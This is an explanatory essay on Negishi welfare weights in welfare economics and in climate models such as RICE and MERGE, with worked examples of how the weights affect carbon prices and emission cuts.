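Adding up the small changes in this way assumes that each person's weight changes with their consumption. Negishi's own weights stay fixed at their values in the market outcome, so the equivalence holds for them only when changes are small. If the project were five times as large, Ana would gain 15 dollars and Ben would lose 10, which is half of what he has. The project would still pass the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the net gain is 5 dollars, but the sum of utilities weighted at a fixed 80 and 20 would fall by about 0.1. Bressler and Heal's claim that Negishi weighting treats utility as if η were zero is true of small changes and of their version of the weights, but a planner with fixed weights still takes some account of how badly a large loss hurts.

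Anyone who adds up people's gains in dollars is using equal money weights, even if they don't mention Negishi. Economists often measure a policy's effect on a person by the change in income that would leave them as well off as before. *Incorporating Social Welfare*, a paper on evaluating public programmes, points out that adding up these amounts implicitly assumes an extra dollar has the same social value for everyone.

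According to *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021), this is one of the problems that led public finance economists to use explicit sums of utility instead.

The choice of currency unit also matters. Economists who compare countries often adjust for purchasing power, because a euro buys more in the Congo than in Germany. Bressler and Heal imagine a policy that benefits Germany by 1 million euros and costs the Congo 1.5 million euros in purchasing power. At the market exchange rate, the Congo's loss is only about 0.83 million euros, so Germany could pay for it in full and keep about 170,000 euros. The policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even though the Congo's loss is larger than Germany's gain after adjusting for purchasing power, because the test counts only money that people can hand over.

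The test's defenders have two main replies to the complaint that nobody has to pay the compensation. The first is that each project should make the total as large as possible and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, which do it better. But Hicks himself noted in 1939 that almost any way of paying compensation affects production, and that any lost production belongs in the calculation too. The second reply is that winners and losers will take turns over many projects, so everyone comes out ahead in the end. Critics answer that the turns are not random, because the test favours whoever can pay more. Bressler and Heal side with the critics where losers have no prospect of compensation. The example of Ana and Ben supports them, because a long series of small projects like the first one would make Ben steadily poorer even though each project would pass the test.

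Whether compensation is possible also affects what counts as efficient. If Ana can pay Ben, turning the project down is inefficient, because both could have gained. If she has no way to pay him, building it and not building it are both efficient, since each is better for one of them. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* makes the general point that, without transfers, the policy outcome with the most dollars is only one of many efficient outcomes.

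Equal money weights are easiest to defend when the same people bear the costs and receive the benefits. Bressler and Heal describe an aid organisation that builds roads in the Congo but values the risk of fatal accidents at what Germans would pay to avoid it, about 87 times the Congolese figure. It would probably never build a road, although the Congolese might gladly accept the risk to have one. Welfare weights don't affect whether the road is worth building, because a person's weight multiplies both their costs and their benefits. But if the organisation could improve health anywhere in the world, valuing risks at what people would pay to avoid them would send most of its money to rich countries.

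### A common scale for utility

The claim that Negishi weights favour the rich assumes that Ana's and Ben's utilities are on the same scale. Dividing Ben's utilities by four would raise his Negishi weight to 80, the same as Ana's, without changing the planner's choices.

A dollar counts the same whoever gets it, whatever the scale. To conclude that Ana counts four times as much as Ben, we also need to know that a dollar does four times as much for Ben, and we cannot learn that from their purchases alone.

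Argenziano and Gilboa propose a scale that people's choices can reveal. They begin with two professors who both want the only reserved parking spot near their department. Frank uses a wheelchair, and Ted walks easily. Most people would give Frank the spot because it matters more to him. Ted would probably agree, even if both professors teach their students that comparing how much something matters to different people has no scientific basis.

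Their unit is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can reliably detect, which in experiments usually means 75% of the time. Ernst Weber, a nineteenth-century German physiologist, found that this change is roughly proportional to the starting amount. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 will need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. Each noticeable step is therefore the same percentage change, so a utility function that counts these steps is logarithmic.

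Standard consumer theory leaves these limits out by assuming that someone who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. The psychologist Duncan Luce showed in 1956 why this assumption fails. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so a drinker is indifferent between any cup and one with a grain more. But few people are indifferent between no sugar and five spoonfuls. Luce's model gives each person a utility function $u$ and a threshold δ, and the person prefers one option to another only when its utility is higher by more than δ. Doubling a person's utility numbers also doubles δ, so the number of noticeable steps between two options stays the same.

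To get from these steps to a rule for society, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, assume what they call Consistency. If a change affects only one person's goods, society prefers it exactly when that person does, and if the person cannot notice it, society is indifferent too. One noticeable step for Frank is then one noticeable step for society, and so is one for Ted, whatever anyone else has. Social welfare must therefore be the sum of everyone's utility, each divided by that person's threshold. (Between whole steps, the theorem allows some leeway.)

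Suppose the smallest change in wealth that Ana and Ben can each notice is one percent. One such step is 80 cents for Ana and 20 cents for Ben. The first project gives Ana fewer than four steps and takes more than ten from Ben, but it passes with Negishi weights because they count each of Ana's steps as much as four of Ben's. Argenziano and Gilboa describe markets as following "one dollar one vote", in contrast to "one person one vote", which counts everyone's noticeable steps equally.

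The weights do not have to rise with wealth if people differ in other ways. If Ana could notice a change of 0.25 percent, a step would cost her 20 cents, the same as it costs Ben, and their weights would be equal. A rich person with a painful illness might get as much from an extra dollar as a healthy person with far less money.

Ng, an economist who derived a similar result in 1975, points out that Consistency is plausible only if people care just about their own goods. If Ted takes up smoking, only his purchases change, but Frank may have to breathe the smoke. Ng would hold other people's utilities fixed instead of their goods. This extends the result to smoke and to public goods such as parks, but data on consumer choices are no longer enough.

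Argenziano and Gilboa discuss a harder case. If a wine connoisseur and a novice have to share a fine bottle and a cheap one, the connoisseur gets the fine bottle because they notice more steps between the two, even though they may have developed that taste only by being rich enough to drink good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa respond by counting steps over a lifetime, so it can be worth giving the novice the good wine now to educate their palate. This helps, but the worry remains that noticing a difference is not the same as caring about it. A piano tuner, for example, hears faults in a concert that the rest of the audience misses, but may not enjoy it any more than they do.

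The scale seems good enough for the comparison that matters most here, between a hungry person who notices one more loaf and a millionaire who doesn't notice its price. But we can only observe how many steps each person notices. Treating one person's step as equal to another's is a moral assumption, which in this theory comes from Consistency.

### Where the inequality comes from

Argenziano and Gilboa attribute the unequal weights to unequal endowments, and criticize markets only for taking this inequality as given, not for creating it. But the weights also depend on prices. A hand weaver and a baker may start with equally valuable skills, but if someone invents a power loom, the weaver's skill loses most of its market value. The weaver's Negishi weight then falls, even though the skill itself hasn't changed. Argenziano and Gilboa are right that trade takes nothing from the weaver, since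 it leaves nobody worse off than if they had kept what they owned, but it does help determine how much the weaver's endowment is worth.

Laws also affect the weights. *How Markets Value the Welfare of the Poor*, a reply to DeLong also written as a dialogue, points out that a Bengali peasant who got a low-skilled job in the United States would have a much larger weight. If the move raised the peasant's wealth tenfold, the weight would rise a hundredfold at η = 2. The main obstacle to moving is immigration law, not the price of a plane ticket. Its conclusion is that a free labour market would do more for the world's poor than generous welfare states that keep them out. That may be true, but it is a claim about how to make poor people richer and does not affect DeLong's calculation of how little they count while they are poor.

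### Two different claims

The claim that a planner with Negishi weights would choose the market outcome is easily confused with the claim that the outcome is good.

It is a theorem that the market outcome maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities, and it holds however people came to own what they own. The weights come from the market outcome itself, so the fact that it maximizes this sum is no evidence in its favour. Nearly every efficient outcome maximizes a sum with some set of weights. In Hammond's example of the dictator who leaves the slaves just enough to survive, suppose that the dictator has 10,000 loaves and a slave has one. With logarithmic utility, a planner who weights the dictator's utility 10,000 times as heavily as the slave's would choose this division.

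The second statement needs a further premise about what people ought to have. A libertarian might say that people are entitled to whatever they acquired without force or fraud, but that argument doesn't need the weighted sum. A utilitarian could reach the same conclusion if a government had already redistributed until it considered a dollar equally valuable in anyone's hands. Its money weights would then be equal, and its ethical weights would be the same as the Negishi weights. With equal ethical weights and identical utility functions, that happens only when everyone has the same amount to spend.

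In DeLong's dialogue, one professor protests that economists are neutral and care about efficiency, not distribution. The other replies that anyone who says distribution doesn't matter has already adopted the market's weights. This is true of an economist who recommends the project that gives Ana 3 dollars and costs Ben 2 because the total is positive. That recommendation treats a dollar as mattering equally to both, which requires Negishi weights. But an economist who reports the two figures and declines to say whether the project should go ahead hasn't compared Ana's gain with Ben's loss, and so hasn't adopted the weights.

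## How RICE and other climate models set the weights

An integrated assessment model joins an economy to the climate in one set of equations. People in the model burn fuel to produce goods, the carbon dioxide warms the planet, and the warming reduces what later generations can produce. A computer searches for the emission cuts that give the highest total utility over a few centuries. In DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus built in the early 1990s, the world is a single region with one average consumer, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give an American's utility relative to an Indian's.

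Nordhaus and Yang (1996) presented RICE, the Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, in *A Regional Dynamic General-Equilibrium Model of Alternative Climate-Change Strategies*. They divided the world into ten regions, which they merged into six for some calculations. Each region has its own population, capital and technology, and everyone has logarithmic utility. Nordhaus and Yang compared three cases, one without climate policy, one in which each country acts in its own interest, and one in which all countries cooperate. In the cooperative case, a planner chooses all emission cuts to maximize a weighted sum of the regions' utilities, so Nordhaus and Yang had to decide how much weight to give each region.

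### Why equal weights swamp the climate question

By Nordhaus and Yang's figures, income per head in China in 1990 was about 2 percent of the American level at market exchange rates. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar adds about 50 times as much utility for the average person in China as for the average American. A planner with equal weights would move money from the United States to China until people in both countries consumed the same amount. A climate policy that costs one or two percent of income would have little effect compared with a transfer that large.

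Modellers saw this as an obstacle to their work. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) quotes Keller and colleagues, who wrote in 2003 that without Negishi weights climate change "would be drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

Closing the obvious channels for transfers does not stop the planner from redistributing capital between regions. A later version of RICE, which Yang and Nordhaus described in 2006, did not allow ordinary capital flows between regions, but it did allow technology transfers. With equal weights, the planner moved so much capital through these transfers that Yang and Nordhaus called the flows "redistributions under the pretext of technological transfers".

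A modeller can keep equal weights and add an explicit rule against transfers, or choose weights under which transfers would not increase the planner's measure of welfare. Nordhaus and Yang chose weights that reflect the actual economic outcome across regions. They explained that they did this because any policy has to start from the world as it is, not to defend the existing distribution of income. According to *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, modellers also chose such weights because they considered large transfers politically unrealistic and wanted a single global carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest total cost in dollars.

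### One weight per region

Nordhaus and Yang began with Negishi's own method, which gives each region one weight for all time. Consumption in 2000 and consumption in 2050 count as different goods, so regions may borrow from and lend to each other, but each must end the last period with no foreign debts or assets. The computer searches for the weights at which every region meets this condition. Nordhaus and Yang call the result the "pure Negishi solution".

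An example with two regions shows what goes wrong. Suppose a rich region and a poor region have equal populations and exist for two periods, fifty years apart. Output per head rises from $40,000 to $80,000 in the rich region and from $4,000 to $16,000 in the poor one. Utility is logarithmic, nobody cares less about the future just because it is later, and there is no investment yet.

With logarithmic utility, the planner divides consumption in proportion to the weights. If the weights are the same in both periods, the ratio of the two regions' consumption also stays the same, even though the poor region's output grows twice as much. The poor region must therefore borrow against its future output. The budgets balance when the weights are about 6.8 to 1. The poor region then borrows $1,700 per head in the first period, more than 40 percent of its output, and consumes about $5,700. It repays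 about $3,600 per head in the second period.

RICE had the same problem on a larger scale. Nordhaus and Yang projected that income per head would triple in the United States between 1990 and 2100 and grow more than twentyfold in China. The pure solution produced capital flows between regions that they considered unrealistically large. They point out that any other way of computing the equilibrium would have led to the same flows as Negishi's method. To limit the flows, they capped a region's current account deficit, roughly what it borrows from abroad in a year, at 10 percent of its GDP, and its net foreign assets at 10 percent of its output.

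### Why limits on lending split the carbon price

A carbon price is what emitters pay for each ton of carbon they release. They cut emissions as long as a cut costs less than the price, so the price equals the cost of the last ton they cut. A planner distributes the cuts so that the last ton costs the same amount of weighted utility in every region. If $p_i$ is the carbon price in region $i$, this means that

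$$w_i\,u'(c_i)\,p_i$$

is the same for all regions. The first two factors together are the region's money weight. The carbon price is therefore uniform only when money weights are equal.

Free lending keeps them equal in both periods. Suppose instead that the weights stay at 6.8 to 1 but the two regions cannot lend to each other, so each consumes its own output. In the first period, the poor region consumes less than the planner would give it, so a dollar there has the higher money weight and the planner sets its carbon price about a third below the rich region's. In the second period, the poor region consumes more than the planner would give it, and its carbon price should be about a third above the rich region's. No fixed weights make the price uniform in both periods, because that would take weights of 10 to 1 in the first and 5 to 1 in the second.

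Nordhaus and Yang faced this difficulty. They assumed that countries could trade emission permits freely, so a permit would sell for the same price everywhere, and they required a uniform price in the solution. Because no fixed weight for each region could produce one, they reset the weights in every period.

| Solution | Weights | Lending between regions | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Negishi solution | One per region | Free and very large | Uniform |
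| Pure solution with limits on lending | One per region | Limited | Differs between regions |
| Time-varying weights | Reset in every period | Limited | Uniform |

### How RICE computes the weights

To find time-varying weights, a modeller alternates between solving the model and updating the weights:

1. Solve the model with any starting weights and without transfers between regions.
2. For every region and period, calculate the marginal utility of consumption and take its inverse.
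3. Use these inverses as the new weights and solve the model again.
4. If consumption has changed, go back to the second step.

Stanton describes a shorter version in which the modeller runs the model once without trade and once more with the new weights. Nordhaus and Yang repeated the process until the weights stabilised, which happened very quickly, though solving the full model still took about six hours on a 1990s desktop processor. They found no sign of a second solution. They then held the weights constant across climate policies so that they could compare all the policies by the same standard.

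Within any one period, these weights make a dollar count the same in every region, so a transfer between regions cannot raise the weighted sum. The ratio between two regions' weights changes as their incomes do. If consumption follows Nordhaus and Yang's income projections, an American has about 50 times the weight of a Chinese person in 1990 and about 6.6 times in 2100.

Equal money weights within each period still leave open how a dollar today compares with a dollar in 2100. If the weight were just the inverse of marginal utility, a dollar would be as valuable in 2100 as today however much richer people had become. The only remaining reason to discount it would be pure time preference, which means giving less weight to utility because it comes later. The 2010 version of RICE therefore multiplies every region's weight by a common factor, $v(t)$:

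$$w_i(t) = \frac{v(t)}{u'(c_i(t))}.$$

To calculate $v(t)$, start with each region's own discount for growth,

$$d_i(t) = \frac{u'(c_i(t))}{u'(c_i(0))},$$

which is the value of a dollar at time $t$ relative to a dollar at the start. In the example with two regions, it is 0.5 for the rich region, where consumption doubles, and 0.25 for the poor region, where consumption quadruples. RICE-2010 averages these factors across regions in proportion to their shares of the world's capital, $k_i$. Earlier versions also used shares of output, with nearly the same results. The formula in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* looks complicated, but it simplifies to

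$$v = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i k_i d_i}{\sum_i k_i/d_i}},$$

which is the geometric mean of two kinds of average. If the rich region owns 80 percent of the capital, the ordinary average of 0.5 and 0.25 is 0.45. The harmonic average, which leans towards the smaller number, is about 0.417. RICE-2010 would use the value between them, $v = 0.433$, for both regions.

RICE-2010 has twelve regions and an η of 1.5. It doesn't allow transfers between regions under any weights, so it doesn't need Negishi weights to prevent them. The weights still equalize the carbon price across regions and give them all the same discount for growth.

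### Balancing budgets in MERGE

MERGE, a climate and energy model that Alan Manne and Richard Richels developed, stays closer to Negishi's method. Each region has one weight for all periods, and the modeller adjusts it until the region's spending matches its wealth. Stanton quotes Manne's 1999 explanation that in equilibrium the weight must equal the region's share of the world's wealth, so one can interpret the weights as "dollar voting rights". Because MERGE has logarithmic utility, the rich region in the two-region example would have 87 percent of the votes and the poor region 13 percent.

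*AD-MERGE 2.0* (Amirmoeini et al., 2026) describes how a recent model in this family sets its weights. As in the example of Ana and Ben, the program starts with a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the weights hardly change. It takes its shadow prices from the constraints that the world's exports of each traded good must equal its imports. At those prices, it calculates each region's command over the world's resources from its consumption and trade, and the region's share of the total becomes its next weight.

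RICE and MERGE both set weights that equalize the value of a dollar across regions. RICE sets each region's weight to the inverse of its marginal utility in each period, while MERGE sets the weights so that each region's budget balances over all periods combined. A region in MERGE can therefore import more than it exports for decades if it pays for the difference at another time.

A modeller who reports using "Negishi weights" may therefore mean either method. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* names RICE, MERGE, REMIND and WITCH as popular models with Negishi weights, based on a 2010 description of REMIND and a 2012 description of WITCH. Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling (2021), in *On Differentiated Carbon Prices and Discount Rates*, trace time-varying weights from RICE to the 2008 version of WITCH, a 2002 study using the FUND model, and a 2015 variant of RICE. They add that modelling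 groups used these weights in only some of their publications, so a model's name is not enough to establish which weights were used for a particular result.

### How resetting the weights changes time preferences

Negishi's theorem gives each person one weight for all time. This weight affects how much a person gets compared with others, but because it applies equally to their present and future consumption, it does not affect how they trade one off against the other. Weights that change from period to period alter that tradeoff. Dennig and Emmerling pointed out this flaw, and Anthoff and colleagues worked out its consequences for climate policy.

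The table applies the RICE-2010 formula to the two regions when there is no lending between them. Consumption is in thousands of dollars per head.

| | Rich region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption in the first period | 40 | 4 |
| Consumption in the second period | 80 | 16 |
| Weight in the first period | 40 | 4 |
| Weight in the second period | 34.6 | 6.9 |
| Value of a later dollar to the region's own people | 0.50 | 0.25 |
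| Value of a later dollar to the planner | 0.433 | 0.433 |

The rich region's weight falls by 13 percent between the two periods, while the poor region's rises by 73 percent. A planner with these weights acts as if people in the rich region cared less about their future than they do, and people in the poor region cared more. If everyone's pure time preference were 1.5 percent a year, the planner's effective rate would be 1.8 percent for the rich region and 0.4 percent for the poor region.

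Anthoff and colleagues derive the general rule. If a region's consumption grows at the rate $g_i$ and an average growth rate for the world is $\bar g$, time-varying weights replace the true rate of pure time preference, ρ, with approximately

$$\rho + \eta\,(\bar g - g_i).$$

The planner thus discounts the future too much in slow-growing regions and too little in fast-growing ones. The 2021 paper's abstract states the opposite, that the weights discount future consumption more in countries with high growth, and the published version, Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling (2026), still contains that sentence. But the 2021 paper's derivation and main text both give the direction stated here.

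The distortion can be large. Consumption per head has grown about 3 percentage points a year faster in India than in the United States since 1980. With an η of 1.5, people in the two countries should discount future dollars at rates 4.5 points apart, but time-varying weights remove this entire difference by altering time preferences. Even if the growth gap narrows to one point over the coming decades, the discount rates should still differ by 1.5 points. Anthoff and colleagues compare that difference to the gap in discount rates behind the disagreement between Nicholas Stern and Nordhaus about how urgent climate action is.

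### Why the result is not efficient

Suppose the carbon price in both regions is $20 a ton in the first period and $46 in the second, so that it grows in line with the planner's discount factor of 0.433. The poor region now emits one more ton in the first period and one less in the second, and the rich region does the reverse. World emissions stay the same in both periods, so the climate does not change.

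The poor region saves $20 in the first period and pays $46 in the second. Its people will be four times as rich by then, so they value the later cost at $11.50 in first-period dollars and gain $8.50 overall. The rich region pays $20 in the first period and saves $46 in the second, which its people value at $23, so they gain $3. Both regions are better off, so the planner's solution was not Pareto efficient.

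Anthoff and colleagues prove the result with a rule that Harold Hotelling published in 1931 for resources such as oil. If the price of oil in the ground rises more slowly than the interest rate, its owner does better to pump the oil now and invest the money. Likewise, when a country has a fixed amount of carbon left to emit, its carbon price should grow at the rate at which its people discount future dollars. Countries with different discount rates therefore need carbon prices that grow at different rates, so the prices cannot stay equal. If India's carbon price grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster than the American one, it would have to start at less than half the American price for the two to meet fifty years later.

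Time-varying weights distort saving as well. If the planner also chooses investment, the last dollar that each region invests returns about $2.31 in the second period. People in the rich region would need only $2 to make up for a dollar today, so they would like to save more, while people in the poor region would need $4 and would like to save less.

Nordhaus and Yang defended their solution as a competitive equilibrium in a world where barriers such as investors' preference for their home country limit the flow of capital. They conceded that it might depart from the market outcome if the limits work like rationing. It also departs from that outcome because people in a market with limited lending would still save according to their own time preferences, which the reset weights override. The solution is efficient only for imaginary populations whose patience rises and falls with economic growth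 in exactly the right way.

Tradable permits are a better argument for a uniform carbon price. If countries could trade permits without restriction, carbon prices would converge whatever the planner wanted. Anthoff and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not settle whether such trade would be an improvement, since the trade would also affect the capital market. But a model of permit trade has to include permit payments in each region's budget. Time-varying weights produce the uniform price without trade, by changing how much each region's future counts.

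AD-MERGE 2.0 makes a similar adjustment to time preferences, but openly and without resetting the weights. It multiplies each region's utility by a discount factor that is lower by a certain amount every year. In simplified form, the factor for one year is

$$1 - m + g_i,$$

where $m$ is the return on capital and $g_i$ is the region's growth rate. If capital earns 5 percent and the two regions grow at 1.4 and 2.8 percent a year, which is about what doubling and quadrupling over fifty years require, the modeller assumes that people discount future utility by 3.6 percent a year in the rich region and 2.2 percent in the poor one. The gap of 1.4 points is the same as the one that time-varying weights create in the example. It also removes most of the reason for large loans, because each region is now content to let its consumption grow as fast as its output.

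With these discount factors, fixed weights can lead to an outcome that is efficient under the model's preferences. It is an empirical question whether people in fast-growing countries are more patient, and by exactly this much. Anthoff and colleagues accept that modified time preferences would be justified if they were real, but object to assuming them in order to get a uniform carbon price. Readers can at least find this assumption in AD-MERGE's equations and dispute it, whereas in RICE it is hidden in the weights.

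## What the weights change in climate policy

A planner with Negishi weights gains nothing by moving money between regions. But climate policy still redistributes, because the people who pay for emission cuts are often not the people the cuts protect. The choice of weights can therefore change how much a planner cuts emissions, even in a model that rules out direct transfers.

### Three runs of one model

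The economist Simon Lang measures this effect in the May 2026 version of *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*. Lang solves RICE-2010 three times without transfers: once with RICE's time-varying Negishi weights, once with equal weights and a carbon price that must be the same everywhere, and once with equal weights and carbon prices that can differ by region. In every run, pure time preference is 1.5 percent a year, savings rates are fixed, and the planner chooses only how much each region cuts its emissions in each decade from 2005 to 2595.

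| | Negishi weights | Equal weights, uniform price | Equal weights, regional prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2025 | $25 | $29 | from $5 in Africa to $338 in the US |
| Peak warming since 1900 | 3.00°C | 2.93°C | 2.60°C |
| Total industrial emissions (billion tons) | 3,815 | 3,629 | 3,032 |
| Emissions compared with Negishi weights | | 5% lower | 21% lower |

Equal weights lead to a stricter climate policy than Negishi weights, whether the carbon price is uniform or varies by region. The difference is small if the price has to be uniform. The uniform price is then about 15 percent higher than under Negishi weights, and peak warming is only 0.07°C lower. Allowing regional prices under equal weights lowers peak warming by another 0.33°C. A planner with Negishi weights would choose a uniform price even if regional prices were allowed.

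A region's carbon price under equal weights and its Negishi weight are both inversely proportional to its people's marginal utility. Lang finds that the Negishi weight of the US in 2025 is roughly 70 times Africa's, so the American carbon price under equal weights is also about 70 times the African one. With RICE's η of 1.5, a ratio of 70 implies that the average American in the model consumes about 17 times as much as the average African.

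Compared with the Negishi run, regional prices lead to much lower emissions in rich regions, somewhat lower emissions in middle-income regions and higher emissions in the three poorest, with lower total emissions. The four poorest regions are better off in every period, while rich regions lose over the whole period once the model discounts later gains. After 2150, however, every region consumes more than it would have with Negishi weights, because there is less climate damage. The changes in consumption do little to reduce inequality because they are tiny compared with the gap between an American and an African.

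Cutting a ton for $338 in the US when Africa could cut one for about $5 is wasteful in dollars, but Lang calls the policy "welfare-cost-effective" because it achieves its cuts with the smallest loss of utility when there are no transfers. If the regions could trade emission permits, an American company might pay an African seller $100 for a ton that costs $5 to cut. The company would save $238, and the seller would make $95.

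*Optimal global climate policy and regional carbon prices* (2020) proposes the outcome with regional prices as a natural reference point for international negotiations. According to Lang, it also notes that permit trade starting from this outcome would lead to lower total emissions and a smaller burden on the poorest countries than imposing a uniform price at the outset.

Different carbon prices could also drive steel or cement plants out of regions where the price is high. RICE leaves this problem out because its regions do not trade with each other. Lang answers that countries could tax carbon-intensive imports at the border or commit to binding limits on emissions.

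### Why equal weights could have lowered the price

Equal weights can lead to deeper or shallower emissions cuts, depending on who suffers the damage and who pays for the cuts. A simplified, two-region version of Lang's model shows this.

Suppose a rich region has two thirds of the world's output and one third of its people, and a poor region has the rest, so the average person in the rich region is four times as rich as the average person in the poor one. Assume also that utility is logarithmic, that one more ton of carbon dioxide does $15 of damage in each region, and that each region's cuts grow in proportion to its carbon price. When a uniform price rises, two thirds of the extra cuts take place in the rich region because its economy is larger.

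With Negishi weights, the planner adds up the damage in dollars and sets a price of $30 a ton. At that price, cutting one more ton costs the world as much as it saves. The rich region pays $20 of that cost and avoids $15 of damage, while the poor region pays $10 and avoids $15. A slightly higher price would therefore leave the rich region a net $5 worse off for each extra ton cut and the poor region $5 better off.

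A dollar matters four times as much to the poor region, so a planner with equal weights values its $5 gain four times as highly and raises the carbon price to $37.50. At that price, cutting one more ton would leave the rich region $10 worse off and the poor region $2.50 better off, so the welfare loss and gain would be equal.

Now suppose the poor region has many old coal plants that are cheap to close, so two thirds of the extra cuts take place there. At $30, the poor region pays $20 for each extra ton and avoids only $15 of damage. A planner with equal weights would now lower the price to $25. The Negishi price is still $30, because it depends only on the total damage in dollars.

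In general, equal weights raise a uniform price exactly when

$$\frac{D'_{\text{poor}}}{D'_{\text{rich}}} > \frac{C''_{\text{rich}}}{C''_{\text{poor}}}.$$

Here $D'$ is the damage that a region avoids when the world emits one ton less, and $C''$ is how steeply the cost of cutting the last ton rises as the region cuts more. A region where this cost rises steeply makes few extra cuts when the price goes up, so it pays little of the extra cost.

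Regional prices make deeper cuts more likely. In the original example, a planner with equal weights would charge $75 in the rich region and $18.75 in the poor one, and the world would cut emissions 88 percent more than with Negishi weights, or 25 percent more with the coal plants. Regional prices let the planner spare the poor region most of the cost while still counting the damage there at four times its dollar value. Total cuts would fall below the Negishi level only if the poor region made more than four fifths of the extra cuts under a uniform price.

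Growth matters too, because people pay for cuts now and most of the damage comes later. In Lang's example, the Global South has 3.7 times as many people as the North, the North is 3.2 times as rich per head, and damage is the same share of output in both. With an η of 1.5 and no difference in growth, the two sets of weights lead to the same uniform price. If the South's population grows by 2 percent a year for fifty years while the North's stays constant, the price with equal weights is 29 percent higher, since climate change will harm many more people in the South.

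Faster income growth in the South has the opposite effect. If incomes there grow by 4 percent a year instead of 2, and northern incomes still grow by 2, the gap shrinks from 29 to 16 percent. The people who suffer the damage will be richer when it occurs, so a planner with equal weights gives less value to each dollar they lose.

### Votes by wealth and votes by population

Each region also has a uniform world price that would be best for its own people. In the example without the coal plants, each region avoids $15 of damage for every ton the world cuts. The rich region pays for two thirds of the extra cuts, so its best price is $15 divided by two thirds, or $22.50. The poor region pays for one third, so its best price is $45. Both prices are higher than $15 because a uniform price makes the other region cut as well.

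The Negishi price of $30 is an average of $22.50 for the rich region and $45 for the poor region, weighted by each region's share of world output, which is two thirds for the rich region. The price with equal weights is $37.50 because it weights the regions by population, and two thirds of the world's people live in the poor region. Lang describes Negishi weights as "one dollar, one vote" and equal weights as approximately "one person, one vote".

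These results assume that the damage from a ton of emissions does not depend on how much the world has already cut. They also assume that the slope of a region's cost curve is inversely proportional to the size of its economy, so that an economy twice as large makes twice as many extra cuts when the price rises. The result for equal weights also needs logarithmic utility, and climate policy must leave the ratio of consumption between the regions about the same.

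RICE has an η of 1.5, which gives the poor more influence than their share of the population. In the example, the poor region would have 67 percent of the people but 80 percent of the votes, and the price would be $40.50. The voting is only an analogy, since both planners take averages. In a real election between the two prices, the poor region's majority would choose $45. Lang notes that in the economist Martin Weitzman's model of a world climate vote, the median voter's preferred price likewise wins.

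For RICE's twelve regions, Lang calculates both the price each region would pay under equal weights and the uniform price that would be best for it:

| Region | Own price in 2025, equal weights | Best uniform price for the region in 2025 | Peak warming at the region's best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $338 | $30 | 2.99°C |
| Other high-income countries | $233 | $34 | 2.86°C |
| Japan | $232 | $35 | 2.72°C |
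| European Union | $199 | $63 | 2.42°C |
| Russia | $78 | $7 | 3.98°C |
| Latin America | $48 | $38 | 2.91°C |
| Middle East | $44 | $37 | 3.00°C |
| China | $32 | $13 | 3.00°C |
| Eurasia | $24 | $7 | 3.65°C |
| Other Asia | $10 | $27 | 3.00°C |
| India | $10 | $29 | 2.94°C |
| Africa | $5 | $64 | 2.40°C |

The best carbon price for a region does not depend only on how rich it is. The best price for the European Union is almost the same as for Africa, because emission cuts quickly become expensive in Europe and most of the extra cuts from a higher price would take place elsewhere. Russia and the Eurasia region can cut emissions cheaply and suffer little climate damage, so a price of $7 is best for both. The best price for the US in 2025 is $30, slightly more than the planner sets with either set of weights, but by 2085 it is lower than both of the planner's prices.

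### How much depends on Africa

Africa has the lowest Negishi weight and the highest damage relative to its economy. It also has the fastest population growth and a fairly steep cost curve, so a higher uniform price brings it large benefits at a modest cost. Its fast income growth partly offsets this.

Lang tests Africa's role with two further runs of the model, both with a uniform carbon price. In the first, Africa's welfare weight is zero and people in all other regions count equally. The carbon price then follows nearly the same path as with Negishi weights. In the second, Africans count equally too, but a given rise in temperature does the same damage in Africa, relative to output, as in the US. Warming again peaks at 3.00°C in both runs.

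So the higher uniform price comes almost entirely from RICE's damage function for Africa. The weights of the other eleven regions matter little, because their differences roughly cancel out. If RICE overstates how badly warming will hurt Africa, equal weights might leave the uniform price unchanged or even lower it. The result for regional prices probably depends less on that estimate, because inequality itself favours deeper cuts when prices can differ, as in the coal plant example.

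### Other comparisons

Anthoff's *Optimal Global Dynamic Carbon Abatement* (2011) is the earlier study closest to Lang's. Like Lang, Anthoff compared true Negishi weights with equal weights, using the FUND model with sixteen regions, and calculated how carbon prices should differ between regions over a century if lump-sum transfers are impossible. Lang adds the case of equal weights with a uniform price, which shows how much the weights matter when the planner can set only one price.

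Some comparisons look similar but don't use Negishi weights. According to Lang, *Optimal global climate policy and regional carbon prices* replaces the Negishi solution with a model in which everyone consumes the world average. A dollar is then worth the same to everyone even with equal weights, so the planner has no reason to treat a poor region's costs differently. This removes inequality from the model, whereas Negishi weights leave it in and offset it.

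Modellers can also keep the weights equal and change only whether carbon prices may differ between regions. In a version of RICE with a pure time preference of 0.8 percent a year, warming peaks at about 2°C with regional prices and somewhat higher with a uniform price. The uniform price leaves the three poorest regions worse off for decades than they would be without any climate policy, while regional prices make them better off over the same period. FUND likewise allocates a larger share of emissions to developing regions when prices can differ.

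Equal weights still determine the level of the uniform price in such a comparison. That price is easy to mistake for the Negishi price because economists often call it the cost-minimizing one. Like the comparison between Lang's two runs with equal weights, this one measures what poor regions lose when everyone has to pay the same price.

### Inequality inside regions

RICE treats Africa as a single average consumer, so in the model a banker in Lagos and a farmer in rural Malawi have the same income. In *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices*, Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues (2015) split each of RICE's twelve regions into five income groups to create NICE, the Nested Inequalities Climate-Economy model. They used equal weights instead of Negishi weights and required a uniform carbon price. They asked how much the best price depends on who within a region suffers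 the damage.

Two equally large groups illustrate the possibilities. One earns $4,000 a year per person and the other $40,000. Climate damage takes 5 percent of their combined income, or $2,200 for each pair with one person from each group.

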